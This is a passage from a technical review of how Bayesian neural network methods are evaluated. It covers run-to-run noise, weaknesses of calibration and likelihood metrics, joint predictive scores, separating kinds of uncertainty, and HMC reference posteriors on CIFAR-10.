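| CIFAR-10: TAGI better than Adam | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10: TAGI better than VOGN | 1.90 | 0.54 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10: TAGI better than MC dropout | 3.40 | 0.55 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10: Adam better than VOGN | 1.73 | 0.19 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10: Adam better than MC dropout | 3.15 | 0.19 | 16.5 |
| ImageNet: SGD better than VOGN | 0.41 | 0.15 | 2.7 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the value in the last column has to reach about 3 to 4, instead of the usual 2, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a gap. The value for TAGI's advantage over backpropagation is far below that. A 95% interval for this gap ranges from TAGI being about 2.3 points better to about 1.9 points worse, so the experiment cannot show that the methods are equal either.

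TAGI's three runs had a standard deviation of 0.92 points. If the three networks were equally good and made independent mistakes, the underlying standard deviation could not exceed about 0.34 points, the value the test-set formula gives at this error rate. Three such runs would show a spread of 0.92 less than once in a thousand tries. Some TAGI runs therefore probably produced better networks than others, which Jordan did not find for converged SGD training.

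The noise in TAGI's calibration is larger still. Its ECE was 0.143 ± 0.08, compared with 0.082 ± 0.002 for Adam, a gap of only 1.3 standard errors. With this much noise, three runs are too few to establish that TAGI was worse calibrated. VOGN's ECE on the same network was 0.040 ± 0.002, about 26 standard errors below Adam's.

Run-to-run noise is therefore not a reason to dismiss Bayesian methods in general. VOGN's better calibration and lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both too large to be noise, but its small accuracy deficit on ImageNet could be noise. IVON's gain of 0.83 points over SGD on ImageNet would be about six standard errors, even from single runs, if the spread across seeds were near Picard's 0.1. These calculations don't correct for unequal training budgets, which can create a large, repeatable gap.

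### Two studies with small training sets

The most detailed recent work on noise in Bayesian comparisons concerns regression. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used one synthetic and four real datasets to test six methods: a point-estimate network, MC dropout, SWAG, Bayes by Backprop, deep ensembles and conformal prediction, which builds intervals from errors on held-out data. At each training-set size, from 30 up to 500 where the dataset was large enough, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each, and scored the results on a fixed test set.

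Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a predicted distribution with the number that actually occurred. Lower is better. A statistical model of the 50 results then gave the probability that MC dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble:

| Training examples | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm (robot arm) | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
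| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

On Energy, dropout is almost certainly better with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200, so the reversal is due to the amount of data, not noise. On Concrete, even 50 repetitions don't settle which method is better with 200 examples. Every repetition used the same test rows (93 for Yacht), so the probabilities hold only for those rows.

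Zhan and colleagues also define a minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that a new experiment would reproduce with a chosen probability. For a probability of 80% it is

$$\mathrm{MDD}=0.84\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_A-\mu_B)+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the methods' average scores and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ their spreads from one training set to the next. (Their appendix gives the multiplier as 1.28, the value for 90%, but their results fit 0.84.) With 50 synthetic examples, the detectable difference was 0.021 and the actual one 0.015. Dropout was certainly better on average, yet a new experiment would have put it ahead only 72% of the time. This is a lenient standard, because "detecting" a gap here means only getting its direction right, which a coin manages half the time.

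*A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same group's second paper, measures how far a single run can be from the average of 50 runs on six regression datasets, with 10 to 2,000 training examples. Single runs of the point-estimate network could be very unreliable. On Seoul Bike, which records bicycle rentals, only 5.9% of runs with 100 training examples came within 10% of the average. On Tetouan, which records a city's power consumption, almost no runs with 20 examples did. MC dropout was much steadier. At its own worst training size, 65.8% of runs came within 10% on Seoul Bike and 36.2% on Tetouan.

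For Seoul Bike, the paper reports that the typical error of a single point-estimate run with 100 examples is 93.6% of the average. But the scores it lists have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.48, or about 50% of the mean, so one of these figures is probably wrong. Either error is large enough to make a single run unreliable.

Here the ordinary baseline is the unstable method, and a bad baseline run would make a Bayesian method look better than it is. The instability probably comes from the training loss, which divides the squared error by a variance that the network predicts along with the mean. Predicting a large variance lowers the loss on a bad prediction, but it also weakens the gradient that would correct that prediction. A modified loss that limits this effect removed most of the instability.

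Both studies used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so extending their findings to image classifiers is an inference. The 5.9% figure should not be carried over, because image classifiers do not predict a separate variance and Zhan and colleagues found no such spikes on four two-class classification datasets. For image classifiers trained on the full CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the seed studies by Jordan and Picard are better evidence and show spreads of a few tenths of a percentage point or less.

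### What a report needs

A comparison should report the number of seeds, what changed between runs, and whether the "±" values are standard deviations or standard errors. With three runs, the standard deviation is about 1.7 times the standard error. The comparison should also include an interval for the gap itself, since readers cannot reliably judge a gap from two separate error bars.

Researchers can work out the smallest detectable difference before training anything. For an 80% chance of finding a true gap with a test that gives false alarms 5% of the time, and $k$ runs of each method, it is roughly

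$$\delta\approx2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{k}}$$

| Runs of each method | Both spreads 0.15 points, as in Jordan's runs | Spreads of 0.92 and 0.26, as for TAGI and Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

The entries for three and five runs are somewhat optimistic, because the spread is hard to estimate from so few runs. Confirming a true gap of 0.2 points would take about nine runs per method in the first case and about 180 in the second.

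Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating how often method A beats method B across repeated runs, and calling A better only if that rate is convincingly above 50% and plausibly at least 75%. In their simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of real improvements and raised false alarms about 10% of the time. Their rule missed about 30% and raised false alarms about 5% of the time. By the same measure, TAGI would beat the Adam baseline in about 58% of repetitions, assuming normally distributed errors.

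Tables with many scores need a stricter threshold. If 15 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 54%.

Saving every network's prediction for every test image takes little storage and makes paired tests possible. One can compute each method's error rate on each image across several seeds, take the difference between the methods, and divide the standard deviation of these differences by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of test images. For converged networks, this standard error accounts for variation from both the test images and the seeds. Publishing the predictions would also let a later group run a paired test against a baseline it did not train. Nguyen and Goulet could not do this because they had only the averages from 2019.

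## What accuracy, likelihood and calibration error each miss

Repeated runs can show that a gap between two networks is real, but the gap matters only if the score measures something useful. Three invented classifiers illustrate how much the usual scores leave out. The task has two classes, and each classifier picks the right one on 90% of images:

- A gives its pick a probability of 0.90 on every image.
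- B gives its pick 0.99 on every image.
- C gives its pick 0.99 on 80% of images and 0.54 on the other 20%, and its picks are right at exactly those rates.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL | Brier score | AUROC, correct against wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.180 | 0.50 |
| B | 90 | 0.09 | 0.470 | 0.196 | 0.50 |
| C | 90 | 0 | 0.183 | 0.115 | 0.90 |

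All three have the same accuracy, and A and C have the same ECE, but C is far more useful. Suppose a person can check 200 of every 1,000 images. With C, the person can check the 200 doubtful ones, which leaves 8 mistakes in the other 800. A doesn't distinguish doubtful images from the rest, so the person would have to pick 200 at random, which leaves about 80 mistakes.

Here, ECE detects only B's fault, which is also the easiest to repair. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.09 turns every 0.99 into 0.90, which makes B identical to A. No correction of this kind can turn A into C, because A's output is the same for every image.

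### Proper scores and their two parts

NLL and the Brier score both rank C first because they are strictly proper. Let $r$ be the true class probabilities for an image and $p$ the probabilities that a classifier reports. A score $\ell(p,y)$ for which lower is better is proper if reporting the truth is the best policy on average:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim r}[\ell(r,y)]\le\mathbb E_{y\sim r}[\ell(p,y)]\quad\text{for every }p$$

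A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probability gives a better expected score than any other report. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) has this property. For example, when the true probability is 0.9, reporting 0.9 gives an expected NLL of 0.325, while reporting 0.8 gives 0.362 and reporting 0.99 gives 0.470.

Accuracy is a proper score but not a strictly proper one, since in this case any reported probability above one half gives the same accuracy. ECE is not a proper score. C could report 0.90 for every image, discarding its information about which images are hard, and its ECE would stay at zero.

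The split into calibration and refinement holds for the average of any proper score, as Jochen Bröcker showed in 2009. Let $q$ be the actual class frequencies among all images that receive the output $p$. Then

$$\mathbb E[\ell(p,y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb E[d(p,q)]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[e(q)]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

For NLL, $d$ is the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$, and $e$ is the entropy of $q$. For the Brier score, $d$ is the squared distance between $p$ and $q$, and $e$ is $1-\sum_k q_k^2$. B's NLL of 0.470 consists of 0.144 for calibration and 0.325 for refinement. A has the same refinement part and no calibration part. C has no calibration part either, but its refinement part is only 0.183 because its outputs separate easy images from hard ones. Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration part, so comparing networks after scaling mainly compares their refinement.

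### Faults of expected calibration error

ECE depends on the choice of bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.91 to half of the images and gets 99% of them right, then assigns 0.99 to the other half and gets 91% right. In a bin from 0.9 to 1.0, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.95 raises the ECE to 0.08.

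More bins bring a different error. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a positive measured ECE, because the accuracy in each bin fluctuates by chance and the absolute value turns every fluctuation into a positive gap. With $n$ test images spread evenly over $M$ bins and an accuracy of about $a$ in each, the expected result is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{M\,a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy, this is 0.011 with 10,000 images in 20 bins, 0.034 with 1,000 images in 20 bins, and 0.024 with 10,000 images in 100 bins.

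Equal-width bins have a lower floor because an accurate network puts most images in the top bin. If 7,500 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images fall there and the rest spread over ten other bins with about 70% accuracy, the floor is about 0.006. Shen and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.008 for IVON, VOGN and MC dropout on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20. Values this low show that all three methods are well calibrated, but not which is best calibrated.

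Ashukha and colleagues warn that the bias may differ between networks, which would matter more than a uniform bias. They also tested a variant that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, covers all classes and ignores probabilities below a threshold. On CIFAR-100, the variant's ranking of methods changed with the threshold and the number of bins.

Standard ECE checks only the probability of the top class. If a classifier gives cat 0.6, dog 0.4 and truck 0 on every image in a group where 60% show cats and 40% show trucks, its ECE on that group is zero, even though it gives the correct class zero probability on 40% of the images. Binning the full set of probabilities would reveal this, but it takes far too much data. Rounding ten class probabilities to tenths that add up to one gives 92,378 possible combinations, about nine for every CIFAR-10 test image.

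A constant prediction can have a perfect ECE, and on unbalanced data its other scores can look good too. If 90% of the images belong to one class, a program that always predicts that class with probability 0.90 gets the same accuracy, ECE and NLL as A. Berta and colleagues raise a similar objection to judging corrections by calibration error alone in the CalArena benchmark. They found that corrections that sort predictions into bins did well on ECE with 15 bins but poorly on the Brier score. Binning gives many different predictions the same value, and ECE does not penalise the lost detail.

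### Calibration estimates without bins

Some of these faults come from the estimator, and researchers have recently tried to improve it, but there is a limit to what any estimator can achieve. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a version of a known result on the squared form of ECE. If a classifier's outputs cover some interval around a probability $c$, then for any estimator there are data on which its average error is at least $c(1-c)/2$, however many test examples it uses. At $c=0.5$ that is 0.125, while squared ECE is usually well below 0.01. In these worst cases, accuracy jumps erratically as confidence changes, which is unlikely in practice.

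Their own measure, rankECE, uses the order of the predictions. For a two-class task, let $Z_i$ be the predicted probability of the first class and $Y_i$ be 1 if that class is right and 0 otherwise. After sorting the examples by $Z$, one multiplies each error by its neighbour's:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_i-Z_i)(Y_{i+1}-Z_{i+1})$$

The measure multiplies the errors of neighbouring predictions, which have nearly the same predicted probability but independent labels, so chance errors average out and only a shared bias remains. Let $Y$ be 1 if a prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $Z$ be its confidence. Classifier B's error, $Y - Z$, is 0.01 when it is right and −0.99 when it is wrong, and averages −0.09. The products of neighbouring errors average 0.0081, the square of B's ECE. If the relation between confidence and accuracy is smooth enough, the gap between the measure's expected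 value and the true squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The expected value never exceeds the true squared error, and it is zero only for a calibrated classifier.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures a classifier's miscalibration by how much recalibration would improve it. The method fits a flexible correction on four-fifths of the test data, measures how much the correction lowers a loss on the remaining fifth, and repeats this with each fifth held out in turn. On average, a poor correction can only make the estimate too low, so fitting noise does not inflate it.

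The new method was tested on 344 classifiers of tabular data. Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real classifier, so new labels were drawn from a fitted model of how outcomes depended on each classifier's predictions. On two-class tasks, most estimators that fit and score on the same examples overestimated the true error in 69% to 98% of draws, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method.

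In these tests, binned ECE with equally filled bins was about as accurate on two-class tasks as the default new method, and older-style estimators were better at ranking models there. The new method's advantage is clearest with three or more classes, though it typically recovered only about 72% of the true error. The tests include no image classifiers.

### Faults of negative log-likelihood

A few confident mistakes can dominate NLL. Classifier B is wrong on 10% of images, and those images account for 98% of its NLL. Classifier C makes 80 mistakes at a confidence of 0.99 in every 10,000 images. If it gave the right class a probability of $10^{-20}$ instead of 0.01 on ten of them, its NLL would rise from 0.183 to 0.224, while its accuracy would not change and its Brier score would rise by only 0.00004. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score partly because NLL can be infinite. Such a severe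 penalty is sometimes appropriate, since a system that treats a real possibility as impossible may take no precautions against it.

NLL also penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. When the true rate is 0.9, predicting 0.99 adds 0.144 to the expected NLL and predicting 0.8 adds 0.037, though the two gaps are about the same size. This helps explain how MC dropout could have a better NLL than Adam on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 despite lower accuracy and twice the ECE, since dropout's miscalibration was mostly underconfidence.

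A better NLL can come from accuracy alone. A classifier that always predicts with 0.99 confidence and is right 95% of the time has an NLL of 0.240, which beats A's 0.325, but its ECE is 0.04 and A's is zero. Ashukha and colleagues found that the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 across their networks, and above 0.95 after temperature scaling. An NLL column therefore often repeats much of what the accuracy column shows.

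### Faults of AUROC

The AUROCs of TAGI and its baseline probably describe different tasks. Even when two AUROCs both measure how well a network detects its own errors, comparing them can mislead. Ashukha and colleagues consider such figures incomparable because each network makes different mistakes, so each is scored on a different set of errors. Suppose C improves until it gives its pick a probability of 0.54 on only 5% of images and 0.99 on the rest, and its picks are right at those rates. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 96.75% and its NLL falls from 0.183 to 0.088, but its AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.84. The AUROC falls because the improvement removed mostly mistakes that were easy to flag, so a larger share of the remaining ones are confident.

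This problem does not arise when the groups are familiar and unfamiliar images, because those groups are the same for every network. For error detection, one alternative is to let a network decline the images it is least certain about and plot its accuracy on the rest as it declines more. The area under this curve is larger when the network makes fewer mistakes and when it is better at spotting the ones it makes.

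Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared methods on ImageNet by error-detection AUROC, which measures how well a network separates its own correct and wrong predictions, and by the area under the accuracy curve. Evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, clearly had the best AUROC, but they were less accurate and did worse than other methods on the area under the accuracy curve. Most other methods, including MC dropout and deep ensembles, had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation were no better than that network on AUROC but had a much lower ECE.

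### Predictions for several inputs at once

Accuracy, NLL, ECE and AUROC all score predictions one image at a time, so they miss how predictions for different images depend on each other, which a distribution over weights is supposed to capture. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. For a single toss, the right forecast for either coin is 50% heads. For two tosses, each of the four outcomes has a 25% chance with the fair coin, while the other coin has a 50% chance of two heads and a 50% chance of two tails. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the second coin first, keep it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair coin, but single-toss forecasts cannot lead to this plan because they are the same for both coins.

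A Bayesian neural network can represent the difference because each sampled weight setting stands for one possible state of the world. Its joint prediction for $\tau$ inputs multiplies within each setting before averaging:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau\mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau,D)\approx\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p(y_t\mid x_t,w^{(c)})$$

For the second coin, a Bayesian network that averages two equally weighted settings, one giving heads 100% and the other 0%, correctly gives two heads in two tosses a probability of 50%. A point-estimate network that gives heads 50% treats the tosses as independent, so it gives two heads only 25%. Both networks give heads 50% on a single toss, so their single-toss scores are the same.

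The testbed measures this on synthetic problems. A randomly generated network with two hidden layers assigns labels to points in the plane, and each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 of them. Since the generating network is known, Osband and colleagues could compute the KL divergence between the true probabilities and each method's prediction, for one input and for ten inputs together. They tuned every method by grid search:

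| Method | Accuracy | ECE | KL, one input | KL, ten inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| MC dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
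| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A hypermodel is a network that turns random numbers into weights for a second network. Prior functions are fixed random networks. Adding one to each member of an ensemble keeps their predictions different where there are no data. The methods score almost the same in the first three columns but differ clearly in the last. Langevin sampling, the method closest to exact Bayesian inference, did best but used orders of magnitude more computation than its competitors. MC dropout, deep ensembles and Bayes by Backprop did no better than the ordinary network.

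Osband and colleagues then used the methods to make decisions. At each of 50,000 steps, a program drew a weight setting from the method's distribution and chose, from 1,000 actions, the one with the highest predicted reward under those weights. They left out Langevin sampling because it needed too much computation. The total reward lost through bad choices correlated strongly with the ten-input score but not significantly with the one-input score.

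The tie on ECE may not hold outside this small, favourable testbed, where the trained networks resemble the one that generated the data and the tuning minimised a mix of the one-input and ten-input scores. On image benchmarks, the methods' ECEs differ widely.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, extended the test to real data, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. With ten random images, learning the label of one barely changes the right prediction for another, so scoring the labels jointly adds almost nothing. They therefore drew two inputs at random and filled the ten places with repeats of those two. Repeating a single input would not be enough, because a method that ignored its inputs and assumed one shared, unknown rate for all labels could score perfectly.

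On ten datasets, with networks of two hidden layers, no tuned method was significantly better than the ordinary network at predicting the label of one input at a time. Scores for predicting the labels of several inputs jointly differed widely between methods, and a method's average joint score on real data had a correlation of 0.94 with its score on the synthetic testbed.

This test has its own bias on real images, because each repeated image keeps the same label. The score therefore favours methods that treat all uncertainty as something a single label would resolve. But one label does not resolve the uncertainty about a scrawled digit on which human labellers disagree.

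Later methods are designed to improve the joint score. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) attaches a small extra network, the epinet, to an ordinary one and reports better joint predictions on the testbed with less computation than competing methods.

### Do the methods separate two kinds of uncertainty?

Uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, while uncertainty about the other is epistemic. Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether methods meant to report the two separately do so. They applied 18 methods to a pretrained ResNet-50, trained each for 50 epochs on ImageNet and ran the best settings with five seeds. They repeated the tests on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, adding a 19th method.

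Mucsányi and colleagues applied the usual entropy split to the twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions. On ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, so images with a high value on one usually had a high value on the other. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.93. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

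They also checked each kind of uncertainty against an outside standard. For aleatoric uncertainty, the standard was how much human labellers disagreed about an image, and nearly all methods had a rank correlation with it between 0.37 and 0.46. For epistemic uncertainty, each method had to tell clean ImageNet photographs from corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes, did best, but it had trained on the same corruptions at the same strength, and its lead disappeared on stronger ones.

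Its estimates were unrelated to human disagreement, which makes it useful alongside a second estimate. When it was paired with the ordinary network's own uncertainty, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.15, and neither needs a distribution over weights. However, the networks had all converged on a very large training set, and epistemic uncertainty may be easier to isolate when data are scarce.

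A poor balance between the two kinds can hide behind good average calibration. *JUCAL* describes ensembles that are overconfident far from the training data and underconfident close to it, with errors that cancel in the average. One temperature cannot correct both, because it moves all predictions in the same direction. The remedy uses two numbers, fitted to minimise NLL on held-out data. If $f_m$ are the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average over all $M$ members, the corrected prediction is

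$$\bar p=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f+c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right)$$

The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature, and $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the disagreement between members. Stretching mainly changes predictions where the members differ. On text-classification tasks, this correction lowered NLL by up to 15% compared with existing corrections, and in some cases five corrected networks beat 50 networks with temperature scaling.

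Method rankings may also depend on the dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.5 or less between method rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for nine of their thirteen tasks. A method that ranks first on CIFAR-10 for calibration or error detection may therefore rank far from the top on a larger problem.

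## Whether the results test Bayesian inference or only approximations to it

MC dropout, VOGN and TAGI all approximate an average over the posterior that nobody can compute exactly. If one of them scores badly, the exact average may also predict badly, or the approximation may be far from it. A good score is just as ambiguous, because it may not come from Bayesian averaging. Most of IVON's accuracy gain over SGD came from its mean weights alone, before any averaging, so noisy training may explain that gain better than the posterior does.

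To tell whether the results reflect Bayesian inference or only the approximations to it, someone has to compute the posterior average for a realistic image classifier as accurately as possible, however much compute that takes, then check whether it beats ordinary training and which less compute-intensive methods resemble it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*

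### How HMC samples a posterior

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape where high posterior density means low ground. Let $f(w)=\log p(D\mid w)+\log p(w)$, which is the log of the posterior up to a constant. Each round begins with a random push, a momentum $m$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. The computer then simulates the slide in many small steps of size $\Delta$:

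$$m\leftarrow m+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\Delta\,m,\qquad m\leftarrow m+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w)$$

At the end of the slide, HMC accepts the new position $w'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left[f(w')-f(w)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert m'\rVert^2\right]\right\}$$

and otherwise stays where it was. A perfect simulation would conserve the particle's energy and always be accepted, so this test corrects for the errors of finite steps. The intractable constant $p(D)$ cancels out of the difference. Given enough rounds, the accepted positions are samples from the true posterior.

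An invented example with one weight shows why long slides help. Suppose the posterior is a standard Gaussian, the weight starts at 0.5 and the random push is 1.2. The particle swings back and forth, and after a quarter of a full cycle the weight is 1.2 and the momentum is −0.5. The new weight depends only on the random push, so it is independent of the starting weight. After a much shorter slide, the weight would still be near 0.5, and successive samples would be nearly identical.

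Every small step needs the gradient over the whole training set, which takes about as much arithmetic as an epoch of ordinary training.

### The reference experiment

Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, changing the usual training setup so that Bayes' rule applied cleanly. Batch normalisation makes the prediction for one training image depend on the others in its batch, so they replaced it with a layer that handles each image separately. They left out random cropping and mirroring because a loss averaged over random alterations does not correspond to a proper likelihood. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, a number that divides evenly across 512 TPU chips, and trained the ordinary networks on the same images.

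*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with a Gaussian prior of variance 1/5. Each HMC trajectory was a quarter of an oscillation under that prior, which has length $\pi\sqrt{1/5}/2\approx0.70$. At a step size of 0.00001, that takes 70,248 steps per sample, each a full pass through the training data. Three independent chains ran for 290 rounds each, and discarding the first 50 rounds of each left 720 samples. Together the chains took about 61 million epochs, some 2,400 times the work of the 50-network ensemble used for comparison. One sample took about an hour, so a chain took about 12 days. The paper presented HMC as a way to measure the posterior and did not recommend it for practical use.

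The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. SGLD is a sampler that adds noise to small-batch gradient steps. Cyclical SGHMC also adds momentum and a repeating learning-rate schedule.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Same top class as HMC (%) | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 | 70.91 |
| SGD, one network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 | 71.04 |
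| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 | 76.99 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 86.45 | 88.75 | 0.136 | 75.40 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 91.54 | 0.110 | 78.80 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.63 | 92.67 | 0.099 | 76.43 |

HMC beat a single SGD network by 6.2 points and the ensemble by 1.15 points, which is about seven standard errors given the variation between runs. It also had the best likelihood on both CIFAR datasets and on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. This is good evidence for Bayesian averaging itself, because averaging over the posterior predicted better than the single best-trained setting of the weights for the same network and data.

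The evidence for calibration is weaker. Izmailov and colleagues found that SGD had the worst ECE and that the other methods were close together. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022) later scored the published HMC samples, pooling all three chains. On CIFAR-10 the pooled samples had better accuracy than an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks (90.68% against 88.82%) and a better NLL (0.307 against 0.339), but about twice the ECE (0.059 against 0.028), because their averaged predictions were underconfident. On CIFAR-100 they scored better on all three. So even a Bayesian average that took an enormous amount of computation is not necessarily better calibrated than an ensemble.

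The experiment also does not show that a Bayesian network beats the best ordinary one. The SGD network reached 83.44% because it trained without augmented images. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, trained a ResNet-20 with SGD, batch normalisation, augmentation and all 50,000 images, and it reached 92.22%, higher than any HMC result. The conditions that keep the posterior well defined rule out some of the techniques that help ordinary networks perform well.

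HMC's results changed little with the prior, which is often criticised. On both CIFAR-10 and IMDB, HMC beat SGD at every prior variance that Izmailov and colleagues tried, though very small variances hurt its performance. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior favours very confident networks, and that the average of these networks' predictions stays sensible because the networks are confident about different answers. For some test images, the probability of the right class was near 1 in one sample and near 0 in the next.

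HMC is the best reference available, but it has some error, and nobody can prove that it has reached the true posterior, since a large region might lie where no chain has gone. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether the chains agreed with one another, using a standard ratio that is close to 1 when they do. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. It was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were exploring different weights while making similar predictions. One chain also predicted a different top class from the other two for 6% of test images.

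### Corrupted images

The results that most surprised Izmailov and colleagues, in the last column of the table, came from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths. HMC had the lowest average accuracy, level with a single SGD network and about six points below the ensemble. At high strengths, the single SGD network did better than 720 averaged HMC samples. HMC also had worse likelihood than the ensemble. Balabanov and colleagues measured an NLL of 0.879 on these images for the pooled HMC samples and 0.647 for their ensemble.

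Izmailov and colleagues traced HMC's weakness on noisy images to its individual samples. The weight settings HMC samples fit the training images somewhat less well than SGD's solution does. Averaging usually more than makes up for this, but on noisy images the samples are too inaccurate for it to do so. In a small test, they trained networks with two hidden layers on clean MNIST digits and added random noise to the test digits. At one noise level, SGD still got about 60% right and a single HMC sample about 20%. Sampling from a much narrower version of the posterior closed the gap, while changing the width of the prior did not.

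This undercuts an argument for Bayesian methods. Many papers had tested approximate methods on corrupted images and credited their good scores to Bayesian inference. The factorised Gaussian scored 4.5 points above HMC, which suggests that its advantage came from being a poor approximation. HMC did better at detecting unfamiliar images by its low confidence in them. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers was 0.881, against 0.853 for the ensemble, though a method designed for the task reached 0.991.

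### How closely cheap methods follow the reference

The middle columns of the table measure resemblance to HMC instead of accuracy. One is the share of test images where a method picks the same class as HMC. The other, total variation, compares the whole set of probabilities. If $\hat p_{ik}$ is HMC's probability for class $k$ on image $i$ and $\hat q_{ik}$ the other method's, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|\hat p_{ik}-\hat q_{ik}\bigr|$$

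which is zero for identical predictions and one for completely different ones. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so it shows roughly the best score a method could hope for.

Agreement with HMC looks high for every method because accurate classifiers agree on easy images. Two classifiers with the accuracies of HMC and the factorised Gaussian would agree on about 78% of images even if their mistakes were unrelated. Relative to that baseline, the ensemble's 91.5% agreement is much closer to the ceiling of 94.0% than the factorised Gaussian's 88.8%. Total variation ranks the two methods in the same order.

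Deep ensembles, which many researchers call non-Bayesian, came closer to the Bayesian answer than textbook variational inference did. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's argument that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging. However, the comparison tested only one older recipe for variational inference, which started from an SGD solution and trained for 300 epochs. It did not include VOGN or TAGI, and it predates IVON. The overview *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still treats the HMC samples as the gold standard and says that approximations that need less computation often differ from them substantially.

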